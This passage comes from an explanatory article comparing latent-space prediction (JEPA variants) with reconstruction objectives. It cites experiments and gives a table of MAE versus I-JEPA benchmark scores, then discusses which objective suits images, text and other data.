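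Reconstruction also prevented collapse. In a simulation with two groups of data points, a linear probe on the target representation identified the group 99 percent of the time. Without the reconstruction terms, accuracy fell to 54 percent, and adding LeJEPA's penalty raised it only to 82 percent. On five real tabular datasets, such as bank records, a simple neural network averaged 81 percent accuracy with Var-JEPA's representations and 65 percent with an ordinary JEPA's. The same kind of network averaged 82 percent on the raw data, so neither representation helped it on average.

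Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, tested whether reconstruction causes autoencoders to learn noise. They simulated a system with four signal variables and four distracting ones, mixed together in 20 measurements. Each model had to summarize the measurements in four numbers. As the distracting variables grew stronger, a standard autoencoder's summary lost almost all of the signal, while a JEPA's kept it. This result appears to strongly support LeCun's view.

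Potapov and colleagues found a different explanation using principal component analysis, a classical method that finds the directions in which data varies most. When the distraction was strong, it took up the first four components, and components five to eight captured the signal better than the JEPA did. The autoencoder had only four numbers, which encoded whatever varied most. The researchers therefore built an autoencoder that uses more numbers for reconstruction but only the four most predictable ones to forecast the next step. It matched or beat the JEPA except when there was no distraction. The result may not extend to video, because the system was linear and the researchers knew how many signal variables to select, but it does show that a model can reconstruct everything and still separate what is predictable from what isn't.

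### Which data suits which objective

Results on images depend on the task as well as the data. MAE learns by reconstructing hidden pixels. The table compares it with I-JEPA at the same network size, using scores that Giakoumoglou and colleagues collected. MAE trained for 1,600 passes through the data and I-JEPA for 300.

| Task | MAE, pixels | I-JEPA, representations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 77.2% | 79.3% |
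| CIFAR-100 objects | 77.3% | 87.5% |
| Places | 55.0% | 58.4% |
| Plant and animal species | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| Counting objects | 90.5% | 86.7% |
| Judging distance | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Predicting representations works better than predicting pixels for recognizing things, and it takes much less training. Pixel prediction is better for counting, probably because a representation that captures "several cubes" well enough for recognition can fail to distinguish five cubes from six. The encoder discards information before anyone knows which task the representation will be used for.

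The case for latent-space prediction is therefore strongest for images, video and sensor data when the goal is recognition or planning and most of the detail is irrelevant. Reconstruction is better when the exact detail matters or when the system has to produce images. For text, the evidence strongly favours predicting tokens. The vocabulary is small enough for a model to assign a probability to every possible token. A single word such as "not" can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, so an encoder that drops hard-to-predict words may lose that meaning.

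LeCun agrees that token prediction works for text, so he disagrees less about how to learn from text than his attacks on language models suggest. He disputes the sufficiency argument mainly over whether text contains enough information. A robot that learned mostly from video and can clear a dinner table would support him, but only if a system that learned mainly from text couldn't do the same with a similar amount of practice.
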